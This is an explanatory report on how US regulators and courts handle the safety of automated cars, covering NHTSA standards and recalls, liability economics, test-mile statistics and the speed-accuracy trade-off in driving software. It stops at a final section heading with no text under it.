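# Regulating safety-critical real-time systems before and after deployment: standards, crash analysis and vehicle recalls

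## Real-time safety systems and the points at which a regulator can act

A real-time system is a computer system whose output is useful only if it arrives before a deadline. An airbag controller, for example, has failed if it fires the airbag a second late. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people. Many systems are both real-time and safety-critical, including flight controls, pacemakers, railway signalling and the anti-lock brakes in ordinary cars.

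Governments can regulate safety-critical real-time systems ex ante, through requirements that apply before anyone sells or deploys the product, or ex post, through investigation, recall, penalty or liability once a harm or hazard has appeared. The mix varies widely by industry, and for cars in the United States it leans heavily towards ex post regulation. The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), now has to regulate self-driving cars using powers that Congress drew up in the 1960s and 1970s with human drivers in mind.

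### The car as a distributed system

At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 88 feet every second. Latency is the time between an event and the system's response to it, so with half a second of latency the car travels 44 feet before the system responds. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021) points out that an automated car will have to make some decisions in less than a second, using uncertain or inconsistent information.

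The inconsistency arises because engineers build an automated car as a distributed system, a set of computers that each hold their own data, do their own calculations and pass results to one another. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) all produce separate readings of the road many times a second. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who may already be in one camera's view but not in another's. It also uses an analogy from a classic 1985 paper on distributed computing, in which several photographers try to capture a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for any single camera. The photographers cannot all press the shutter at the same instant, and the birds keep moving. If they join their pictures hastily, they may count a bird twice or miss it.

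A car approaching a pedestrian may have only a fraction of a second to respond. Its designers must decide how long it should wait for better information before acting, a choice known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. Many engineers expect cars to exchange data with each other and with traffic lights as well. The distributed system would then span many vehicles, and some of the readings would come from machines built by other companies.

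### Automated driving and driver assistance

Many cars that steer themselves do not count as automated to a regulator. The usual scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The engineering body SAE International maintains it, and NHTSA uses it. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it the whole time. Carmakers have sold Level 2 systems since the mid-2010s.

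Cars at Level 3 and above have an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions without human supervision. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for, are its operational design domain. A Level 3 car, a type first sold in 2021, still needs somebody in the driver's seat who can take over when it reaches the edge of its domain, but a Level 4 car does not. The robotaxis that carry passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and several other American cities are Level 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, but nobody sells one.

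With driver assistance, the driver is a slow part of the safety system. Cooper and Levy cite research for NHTSA on Level 2 and Level 3 designs in which drivers needed an average of 17 seconds to regain full control. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in that time. A supervising driver who has stopped paying attention therefore can't protect against an error that plays out in one second. The Congressional Research Service lists several studies in which drivers grew less vigilant or relied too much on the technology. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the design kept the driver's attention as well as whether the software worked. The question about attention doesn't arise when a Level 4 car crashes, because the company's software was driving and no one was supervising it from the driver's seat.

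### From standard to penalty

Suppose a company's robotaxis brake too late when another car runs a red light. A regulator can address that fault at several points, and these points differ mainly in how many people the fault can hurt before the regulator acts.

A regulator can act earliest by setting a safety standard, which is a binding performance requirement with a test. If a standard required the car to avoid a dummy vehicle crossing its path at a set speed, the company would have to fix software that failed the test before selling the car. Under an approval system, which is stricter, the company may not sell the car until a government body has examined the evidence and agreed.

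Once cars are on the road, regulators learn about problems partly through crash reports that companies must file. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or driver assistance was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. A cluster of similar reports, or complaints from owners, dealers or the police, may lead NHTSA to open an investigation, in which it can demand data from the manufacturer and obtain equipment for testing. These investigations generally last between 4 and 18 months, and robotaxis that brake late may still be carrying passengers during that time.

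If the investigation confirms the fault, the next step is a recall, in which the manufacturer must by law report the defect or noncompliance, notify owners and repair it for free. For a software fault, the repair can be an update instead of a visit to the dealer's workshop. Finally, the regulator can fine a company that has broken the law, for instance by concealing a defect. Cooper and Levy give the example of General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years while at least 124 people died. All regulation after deployment depends on information that the manufacturer usually has first, and the threat of a penalty is one reason manufacturers disclose it.

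A recall repairs cars across the whole fleet, including those that have never been in a crash, but it does not compensate people whom the cars have already hit. Those people can seek compensation by holding the manufacturer liable, through a lawsuit or a settlement. Liability does not itself lead to repairs, though large damages may persuade the manufacturer to make them. Under federal statute, recall remedies are in addition to a person's other legal rights, and a manufacturer that has met every federal safety standard can still be liable at common law, the body of judge-made rules that includes negligence.

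Cooper and colleagues doubt that liability alone could keep real-time systems safe. An injured person would have to prove what went wrong inside a very complicated system, against a manufacturer with far more money. Their doubt seems well founded for automated cars in particular, because most of the evidence is stored on the manufacturer's computers.

### What the Safety Act allows NHTSA to do

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 in response to rising road deaths in the 1950s and 1960s. The agency that enforces it went through several names and departments before Congress re-established it as NHTSA in 1970, as the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) recounts. The Act formally gives its powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who exercises them through NHTSA.

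NHTSA's main power before deployment is to issue federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS). There are dozens, covering equipment from brake hoses and mirrors to seat belts and airbags, and NHTSA estimates that they saved about 866,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. New rules can take a very long time to issue. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all after the deadline.

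Nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks a certificate of compliance. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle complies and fixes a permanent label to it. This is called self-certification, and NHTSA does not check the vehicle before it goes on sale. A company may not issue a certificate if, taking reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

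The standards leave a larger gap for automated cars because they mostly cover things other than driving software. NHTSA wrote many of them for vehicles with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals. A company that wants to leave out the wheel and pedals may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026, NHTSA had granted only one such exemption for an automated vehicle. But a company that keeps the wheel and pedals can meet the standards without showing how well its software drives, and most Level 4 cars so far have kept them. In a 2016 policy document that Cooper and Levy quote, NHTSA acknowledged that no specific federal legal barrier prevented the sale of a highly automated vehicle.

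NHTSA does have power over defects. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* section applies when a vehicle fails a standard or contains a safety-related defect, meaning a fault in design, construction or performance that poses an unreasonable risk. So NHTSA could order a recall of the robotaxis that brake too late at red lights, even though no standard specifies how an automated driving system should handle a junction. Without this power, the agency would have very little control over driving software. How much evidence it takes to show a safety-related defect has long been disputed.

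Before NHTSA can order a manufacturer to notify owners and fix a defect, it must make an initial decision, send the manufacturer the information behind it and publish a notice. The agency can make a final decision and issue the order only after the manufacturer and any other interested person have had a chance to present arguments. If the manufacturer contests the order in federal court, NHTSA may require it to send owners a provisional notice while the case goes on. Even without an order, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell NHTSA and the owners.

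The 1966 Act required manufacturers to tell owners about defects but did not make them pay for repairs. Amendments in 1974 required them to remedy defects for free. The current provision, which comes after *Notification procedures* in the U.S. Code, lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one or refund the price less depreciation.

By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically requires companies to produce data from several phases of clinical trials before it approves a new drug. Cooper and Levy describe the FDA's process as deliberately slow, so that it gives an accurate picture of the drug's safety, while NHTSA allows new products onto the market quickly and must then gather much of the evidence of problems itself. This work depends heavily on NHTSA's staff. The agency reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026,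 down from 790 in 2024.

### NHTSA, the NTSB, the states and the courts

Three other kinds of institution work on vehicle safety alongside NHTSA. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which selects crashes, investigates them separately from NHTSA to explain why they happened, and publishes recommendations. It may pass information to NHTSA, but it cannot order a recall or write a standard.

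The states have traditionally regulated drivers, issuing licences, writing traffic laws and registering vehicles, while the federal government regulates the vehicle itself. Cooper and Levy observe that an automated car upsets this division because the vehicle is the driver. Federal law settles only part of the resulting overlap. A state may not set a standard that differs from a federal one in force for the same aspect of performance. That rule does not restrict states where no federal standard exists, and they have taken different approaches to automated cars.

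Courts come in at two places. They decide claims for compensation, mostly under state law, and federal courts hear manufacturers' challenges to recall orders.

Much of this could change soon. In July 2026 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for standards tailored to driverless vehicles and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). He also wanted mandatory safety management systems, meaning a company's internal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. That same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These might be based on driving abilities that a test can check, such as stopping for a school bus. NHTSA plans to identify these abilities,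 which it calls behavioural competencies, according to an entry in the federal rulemaking agenda.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers would not have to wait for approval of the safety case, so they would continue to self-certify. The bill would also override state bans on automated passenger cars, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described legislation of this kind as unlikely to pass in the current session.

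In a more technical proposal, Cooper and colleagues call on computer scientists to build tools that measure how a system trades speed against accuracy. They expect regulators to use these tools to set limits before deployment and, after a crash, to work out whether the car stayed within them. If that works, it would strengthen both kinds of regulation, but regulators would still have to decide what to demand before deployment and what to leave to later correction. Some faults will show up on a test track and others only after millions of miles, so a regulator that insists on finding them all first will keep every car off the road, including those that would have saved lives.

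## Deciding whether to act before deployment or after harm

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with ex ante regulation, meaning requirements that apply before any harm occurs. Scholars still use its framework, in which four factors determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Economists value liability largely because the prospect of paying victims gives a company a reason to take care.

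### The four factors and automated cars

Fodouop (2023) explains in *The Road to Optimal Safety* that all four factors favour liability for ordinary car crashes. Drivers know best how they are driving, legal costs arise only when somebody crashes, insurance often covers the damage, and victims can usually tell who hit them. Fodouop argues that automated cars reverse two of these factors, knowledge and administrative costs, and that NHTSA should therefore replace the courts as the main source of pressure for safer driving.

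Companies usually know more than the government about how dangerous their products are and what it would cost to make them safer. Liability uses that knowledge, because a company that expects to pay for harm will weigh the danger against the cost of reducing it. A regulator that cannot tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one requirement for all of them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that the best uniform requirement suits a company that poses an average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

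Fodouop's argument about knowledge applies after a crash. An automated car records its surroundings and decisions in far more detail than any witness could, but judges and juries would struggle to obtain and understand the data. NHTSA could demand the data, reconstruct the crash in a simulator and find out whether braking a second earlier would have prevented it. This is a good reason to trust a well-equipped agency over a jury on the cause of a crash, though Fodouop admits that NHTSA had not started building the capacity to do this work. It doesn't show that the agency knows better than the manufacturer how to make the next version safer.

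The courts' lack of expertise also matters less under strict liability than under negligence. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a court applying the negligence rule must work out how much care was enough. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for any harm it causes, so the court does not have to judge the software. Shavell has since proposed strict liability for automated cars, with damages paid to the state and victims relying on their own insurance.

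Liability gives a company less reason to take care when it can't pay for all the harm it might do or doesn't expect to be sued. In Shavell's 1983 model, the best level of spending on care for society, c, minimises c + π(c) × H, where π(c) is the probability of an accident and H is the harm it would do. The company instead minimises c + π(c) × s × min(H, W), where s is the chance that victims sue and W is the value of the company's assets. Suppose an accident would do $10 million of harm, the company has $4 million in assets and victims sue half the time. The company then expects to pay 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million per accident, so it takes only as much care as if the harm were $2 million.

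The largest developers of automated cars can pay for almost any single crash, but a start-up may not be able to. Because a developer's cars share software, one bad update could injure people in several cities in the same week, and the developer would face all the claims at once.

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi knows which company to sue, but a driver who rear-ends a car that braked for no reason may never learn that the other car's software was at fault. The few lawsuits that Fodouop found in 2023 had been settled, had been dismissed on technical grounds or were still undecided. A settlement pays the victim but leaves other manufacturers without a ruling on how much care the law requires.

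Running costs are harder to compare. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while a negligence case starts only after harm. But according to estimates Shavell cited in 2008, such cases cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Automation should make regulation cheaper. Cars with the same software and sensors behave in much the same way, so an agency can learn about a whole fleet by testing a few cars, which isn't possible with human drivers. The companies also already collect and analyse much of the necessary data. Together, the four factors favour more ex ante regulation for driving software than for human drivers, but the manufacturer's superior knowledge is still a reason to keep liability.

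### Using standards and liability together

In Shavell's 1983 model, regulation and liability can work together. Liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would if nobody could sue. But if companies have too little reason to fear a lawsuit, the regulator has to set the standard as though liability did not exist.

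Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also concluded that standards and liability can complement each other, but their reason was that companies do not know how much care a court will demand. They set aside bankruptcy and harm that never leads to a lawsuit.

That uncertainty can lead a manufacturer to spend too much or too little on safety, as an example with invented figures shows. If a manufacturer already takes the amount of care that is best for society, one more dollar spent on safety would save exactly one dollar in expected accident costs. If it thinks a court has a 50% chance of finding it negligent, it expects to save only 50 cents of that dollar itself. But the extra spending also makes a finding of negligence less likely. If expected accident costs are $100 and the extra dollar lowers the chance of losing by one percentage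 point, the manufacturer saves another dollar. Its total saving is $1.50, so it will spend more on safety than is worthwhile for society. If the law is so unclear that the extra dollar lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the total saving is 60 cents, and the manufacturer will spend too little.

Companies tend to take too much care when they are slightly unsure of the legal standard and too little when they are very unsure. A minimum safety standard raises care in both cases, which helps only if companies would otherwise take too little. Even then, Kolstad and colleagues found that the minimum should usually be below the ideal level of care, because fear of a negligence finding will push companies above the minimum. US vehicle law already works roughly this way, since meeting the federal standards does not rule out liability.

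In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave car accidents as an example of a harm with a well-established legal standard, and genetic engineering as an example of one with a very uncertain standard. Automated driving today looks more like genetic engineering did in 1987, because courts have decided so few cases. A minimum standard for driving software would probably help now, but the argument for it may weaken as courts decide more cases.

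In a comment on the 1990 article by Kolstad and colleagues, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that its argument needs a further, fairly mild assumption. Kolstad and colleagues also assumed that companies know exactly what the standard requires and that the agency always enforces it. These conditions will be hard to meet for software that has to handle a huge number of combinations of traffic and timing. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a separate argument for using both. Damages can't fully compensate for death or serious injury, so negligence liability alone leads to inefficient choices.

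### Where recall fits

Recalls, which neither Shavell nor Kolstad and colleagues wrote about, share features with both of the tools they compared, liability and safety standards. A recall comes after deployment, as liability does, but it comes from a public agency, as a safety standard does, and does not depend on a victim's decision to sue. It can also come before anyone is hurt, so it is a precaution for people the cars have not yet hit.

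Recall does fairly well on Shavell's four factors. When NHTSA considers a recall, it has evidence from real roads that nobody had before the car went on sale. A company too poor to pay damages may still be able to send out a software update. Faults can go unnoticed, but a recall doesn't depend on a victim having a lawyer. Investigators spend most of their time on cars that have shown signs of trouble, so the agency avoids the expense of examining every design in advance.

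The threat of a recall alone gives a manufacturer little reason to find a software fault before release, because the repair may cost it very little. Bad publicity adds some pressure, but liability and fines have to supply much of the rest.

### When a test is worth the delay

If recalls work quickly, a regulator can reasonably demand less testing before release. A simple calculation with six quantities shows how much the speed of recalls matters. The values in the table are purely illustrative.

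| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of defects that the test catches | 0.6 |
| p | Chance that the new release has a defect | 0.3 |
| h | Injuries per million miles that the defect causes, if present | 0.1 |
| T | Weeks until someone would otherwise find and fix the defect | 26 |
| b | Injuries per million miles that the new release prevents | 0.2 or 0.05 |
| D | Weeks by which the test delays the release | 8 |

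Suppose the fleet drives m million miles a week. Without the test, a defect would injure h × m people a week for T weeks. The chance that there is a defect and the test catches it is q × p, so on average the test prevents q × p × h × m × T injuries. Delaying the release means going without its benefits for D weeks, which costs b × m × D injuries. Because m appears on both sides, the size of the fleet cancels out, and the test is worth its delay when

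q × p × h × T > b × D

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.47. If b is 0.2, the right side is 1.6, so the test does more harm than good. If b is 0.05, the right side is 0.40 and the test is just worthwhile. The two sides are equal when b is about 0.06.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles on American roads, or 0.77 per million. A release with a b of 0.2 would prevent about a quarter of those injuries. That might be realistic where automated cars replace human drivers, while a b of 0.05 would suit a modest update to cars that already drive well. The eight-week test could therefore be sensible before an update but a mistake before a launch, unless the launch also brings a much higher risk of defects.

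The times can matter as much as the benefits. If the company's own monitoring would find the defect in 13 weeks instead of 26, the left side falls to 0.23 and the test is no longer worthwhile even at the lower value of b. If finding the defect took 18 months, the upper end of the usual range for an NHTSA investigation, the left side would rise to 1.4, still below the right side of 1.6 at the higher value of b. Cutting the test to two weeks has a larger effect. It lowers the right side to 0.40 at the higher value of b, which makes the test worthwhile as long as it still catches 60% of defects. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer quick simulation tests to long road trials where the two catch similar faults.

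Fleet size cancels only if the fleet drives about the same distance every week, and most new fleets grow. If an eight-week delay pushes back the whole expansion, the public loses eight weeks of driving by the later, larger fleet, whereas a defect in the first release would endanger only the people exposed to a small fleet. That favours an early release on a small scale. Fleet size also affects T. A defect that injures one person every 10 million miles would injure someone about once a week in a fleet that drives 10 million miles a week, but only about once in two years in a fleet that drives 100,000.

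A regulator should also consider whether harm can be reversed and who suffers it, which the calculation leaves out. No recall can help a person whom a faulty car has killed, but deaths caused by delaying deployment are just as final. Irreversibility therefore favours precaution mainly when one fault could hurt many people before anyone could stop the fleet. Passengers get most of the benefits of a robotaxi service, while a fault in detecting pedestrians endangers people who never chose to ride in one.

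Public trust could also change the result, because a single shocking crash might set automated cars back by years. Deterrence could change it too, because the calculation treats p as fixed, but a company that expects a test will look harder for defects beforehand. A test that rarely finds defects may therefore still be effective.

### What test miles can prove

A regulator also needs a figure for b, which nobody has measured before the release. The obvious way to measure it is to drive the cars on public roads and count the injuries and deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive, and their best-known figure follows from a shortcut called the rule of three.

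Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is r, and what happens in one mile does not affect the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of r that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is tiny, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/n. In general, if there are no events in n trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

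The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet of 2,500 cars could do it in six months.

But even a good car would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human-driven car would average about three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of having none. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time. A fairer test is whether the death rate is convincingly lower than the human one, which allows for some deaths but takes much longer. The next table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. The last row is the distance at which a car that really is 20% safer than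 human drivers would have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

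A fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Large commercial fleets can cover such distances far sooner, but only after the decision to deploy, with passengers aboard. Road testing before deployment therefore can't establish on its own how often the cars will kill people.

More cars would not fully solve the problem, because companies keep changing the software. Miles driven with an old release are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and a clean record in sunny Phoenix is little evidence about driving in snow. The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Measuring the safety of automated cars also takes longer as they become safer.

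Testing before deployment works much better for dangers engineers can stage. Instead of waiting for another car to run a red light, they can send a dummy vehicle across the robotaxi's path 300 times. If the robotaxi stops in time on every run, engineers can use the rule of three to estimate that its failure rate in that situation is below about 1%. The estimate applies only to the situation they thought to stage, under the conditions they used. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and scenario tests alongside road testing, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

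### Precaution or early deployment

People who want to wait for better evidence often appeal to the precautionary principle. Cooper and colleagues describe it as advice to be extremely careful with innovations whose risks are largely unknown, and to make whoever creates a risk prove that it is acceptable. The argument is strong for automated cars. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence and has a financial interest in interpreting it favourably. If it doesn't have to prove anything before release, the public may first learn of faults when people are hurt. A software fault can also spread to every car in a fleet before an investigation begins.

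The best reply to demands for proof of safety before deployment is that waiting is dangerous too. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013, nearly all of them in crashes that involved human drivers. Cooper and colleagues cite the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, when health authorities quarantined people on the slightest suspicion of contact with the disease. Later analysis indicated that they could have quarantined 66% fewer people and still prevented a pandemic. No company could prove that its automated cars have a low death rate before deploying any, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. This reply does not work against narrower demands. A regulator can reasonably expect a company to show in advance that its cars stop for red-light runners, because the company can test that in weeks.

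Supporters of early deployment add that the cars improve with experience, and that only large fleets can produce evidence about rare events. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whom Fodouop cites, calls overly strict standards "self-defeating" because they delay technology that would save lives. This argument is very hard to rebut if the new cars are much safer than human drivers, since a large b outweighed almost any plausible test in the earlier calculation.

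But nobody knows b at the start, and it could be negative. The estimates come mainly from companies that want to deploy. Fodouop also warns that the industry may settle for cars that are "good enough" instead of continuing to improve them, and that new regulatory requirements will be much more expensive to build in once the cars are widely used.

A staged release partly addresses each side's concern. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies, along with rules designed to be revised as regulators learn more. A company might start with 100 cars in one city and expand only if their record supports it. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, those cars would take about two months to drive 3.9 million miles, enough to give an early warning if they were injuring people much more often than human drivers do. Evidence about deaths would have to come later, from a larger fleet. A regulator that allowed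 the expansion would need to be able to stop it quickly.

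## Measuring how a system trades speed against accuracy

A company can measure its cars' reaction times long before the cars have driven enough miles for it to estimate how often they cause deaths. In a simulator or on a test track, engineers can record how soon the brakes come on after a pedestrian appears. On ordinary roads, they can count how often the car brakes hard unnecessarily. Cooper and colleagues' proposal depends on measurements like these.

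### The proposal

A car's sensors can disagree, and reconciling them takes time. Many computer systems have a fixed setting for how long to spend on such disagreements. A social network may show comments out of order so that pages load instantly, while a cash machine makes customers wait until the bank has confirmed the balance. Cooper and Levy argue that a car may need more than one setting. On an empty country road it may be safest to spend longer checking whether a distant shape is a person, but on a busy street an extra half-second could be catastrophic. The right setting therefore depends on the operational design domain, and they compare it to a dial that moves with the surroundings.

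Cooper and Levy use "accuracy" mainly to mean agreement among the parts of the system, which computer scientists call consistency. A car can also gain accuracy by running a larger, slower model on the same image, or by waiting for a few more frames. All three delay braking, so a regulator can begin by measuring the total delay.

At present the manufacturer's engineers choose how to trade speed against accuracy, in software that nobody outside the company can see. Their choice determines who bears the risk, since stopping abruptly may injure a passenger and stopping late may injure a pedestrian. Cooper and Levy object to leaving such a choice to the company alone.

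Cooper and colleagues therefore ask computer scientists to build tools that measure a system's trade-off between speed and accuracy, and to treat the ability to assess it as no less important than any other technical feature. Ideally the tools would support guarantees, such as a limit on how far the sensors' data can diverge. They also ask policymakers to treat the trade-off as something they can regulate, including by deciding how much of the resulting risk is tolerable. Cooper and Levy add that without such tools manufacturers could blame ordinary bugs on unavoidable uncertainty, and that the tools might spare injured people some of the cost of expert witnesses.

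They offer one precedent, software that Facebook built to monitor and correct inconsistencies between its servers, but acknowledge it would not transfer directly to cars. Neither paper proposes specific limits or describes what a regulator would receive from the tools.

### What a delay costs

The distance a car needs to stop is v × t + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is the rate at which it slows. The first term is the distance it covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

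Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it needs 22.8 metres to stop. The car covers the remaining 7.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, so it must start braking within that time to avoid hitting the pedestrian. If the delay is longer, the square of the speed at impact is v² − 2a(30 − v × t), where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and t is the delay before braking. This gives the figures below.

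| Delay before braking | Speed at which the car hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | It stops just in time |
| 0.5 seconds | 11 mph |
| 0.6 seconds | 16 mph |
| 0.8 seconds | 22 mph |
| 1.0 second | 27 mph |
| 1.7 seconds | 40 mph |

The first tenth of a second of delay beyond the limit adds 11 mph to the impact speed, and the next adds only about 5 mph. This is because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and a short delay makes it hit the obstacle before it can cover them.

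The time available also depends heavily on speed and road conditions. At 30 mph the same car would have about 1.3 seconds. On a wet road where it could brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a car doing 40 mph would need 40 metres to stop once it began braking, so it would hit the pedestrian however quickly its software reacted. The car could avoid the collision only by driving more slowly, and a regulator that examined reaction times but not speeds would miss this.

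### False alarms and the choice of a setting

Software that brakes at the first hint of a pedestrian will also brake for shadows and plastic bags. A needless hard stop can hurt a passenger or cause a rear-end collision.

For a self-driving car, the tradeoff can be plotted as a curve, with the delay before braking on the horizontal axis and the number of needless hard stops on the vertical axis. A car that reacts almost at once makes many needless stops. The curve falls steeply at first, because a few more frames of video are enough to rule out most shadows, and flattens as each further frame adds less. Every point on the curve is a possible setting. A badly designed system lies above the curve, with more delay and no fewer needless stops. Cooper and colleagues put the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 in this category, as neither accurate nor efficient. Better sensors or software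 can lower the whole curve.

The next table uses invented figures to show how one might choose a point. It assumes a city street where the car meets one real emergency every million miles and one in every 1,000 needless hard stops injures somebody. The last three columns are per million miles.

| Delay | Needless hard stops per million miles | Emergencies that end in injury | Injuries from needless stops | Injuries in emergencies | All injuries |
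|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 400 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 seconds | 100 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 seconds | 40 | 15% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 second | 10 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the extra time prevents more injuries than it causes. Increasing the wait from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds prevents 0.30 injuries and causes 0.03. Increasing it again to 0.6 seconds prevents 0.06 and causes 0.10, so the best of the four settings is 0.4 seconds.

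On a fenced road with the same speed limit, emergencies might be 20 times rarer, but vehicles might follow each other so closely that one needless stop in 200 injures somebody. The totals would then be 2.00, 0.50, 0.21 and 0.07, making the slowest setting the safest. Cooper and Levy describe this variation between domains. A single limit for all roads would be wrong for one of these two roads.

The table also counts all injuries equally, although a pedestrian hit by a car will usually suffer more than a passenger jolted by hard braking. On the city street, 0.2 seconds is better than 0.4 seconds only if one pedestrian injury counts for more than ten passenger injuries. Engineers can estimate everything else in the table, but they have no special authority to choose that weight, so there seems to be a strong case for involving the public, even if few people would want to debate the settings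 themselves.

### Deadlines and stale data

Engineers have long controlled delay through deadline analysis. They estimate each task's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on the hardware, and check that the processor would finish every task by its deadline even if they all took that long. This works well for small, predictable programs such as those in airbag controllers.

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) explains that driving software is much less predictable. In one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the software that locates the car has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, while separate timers start the perception software every 100 milliseconds and the control software every 30. The system as a whole can respond late even when each part is on time. For example, an image that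 arrives just after perception has started a cycle may wait almost 100 milliseconds before processing begins. A useful time limit therefore has to cover the entire path from sensor to brake.

Worst cases are also hard to estimate, because execution time depends on the number of objects in the scene and the processor's other work. A single fixed bound tends to be far too high, but the longest measured time plus a margin can be too low. Some engineers instead estimate the probability that a task will exceed a given time. If perception runs ten times a second, it completes 36,000 runs an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of an overrun on each run means about one overrun every 28 hours. With 2,500 cars on the road at once, there would be about 90 overruns an hour.

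With that many overruns, the car needs a fallback, usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. In the Autoware configuration, a separate computer holds copies of the software needed to perform it. Yano and Azumi list the timing of this manoeuvre among the unsolved problems. The timing also involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the software detects an impending overrun too late, the car has no time to react safely, but if it predicts overruns too readily, the car will keep stopping for no reason.

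Even a prompt command may be based on old information. A car at 40 mph moves 2.7 metres in 150 milliseconds, so a reading of that age puts a stationary pedestrian 2.7 metres too far away unless the software corrects for it. If two sensors take readings 50 milliseconds apart, they will place a van crossing at 30 mph in positions 67 centimetres apart. Engineers can limit the age of data and the time between readings that the software combines. Cooper and colleagues would like these limits to be derived from a formal analysis of how much inconsistency the system can tolerate. They also suggest cutting unnecessary communication, since a car needs to exchange data only with vehicles close enough to matter.

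Five years later, Yano and Azumi found methods for each separate timing problem, but no combination of them that can fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system. The hope for formal guarantees therefore looks optimistic, and regulators will have to rely mostly on measurement for now.

### Scores that penalise delay

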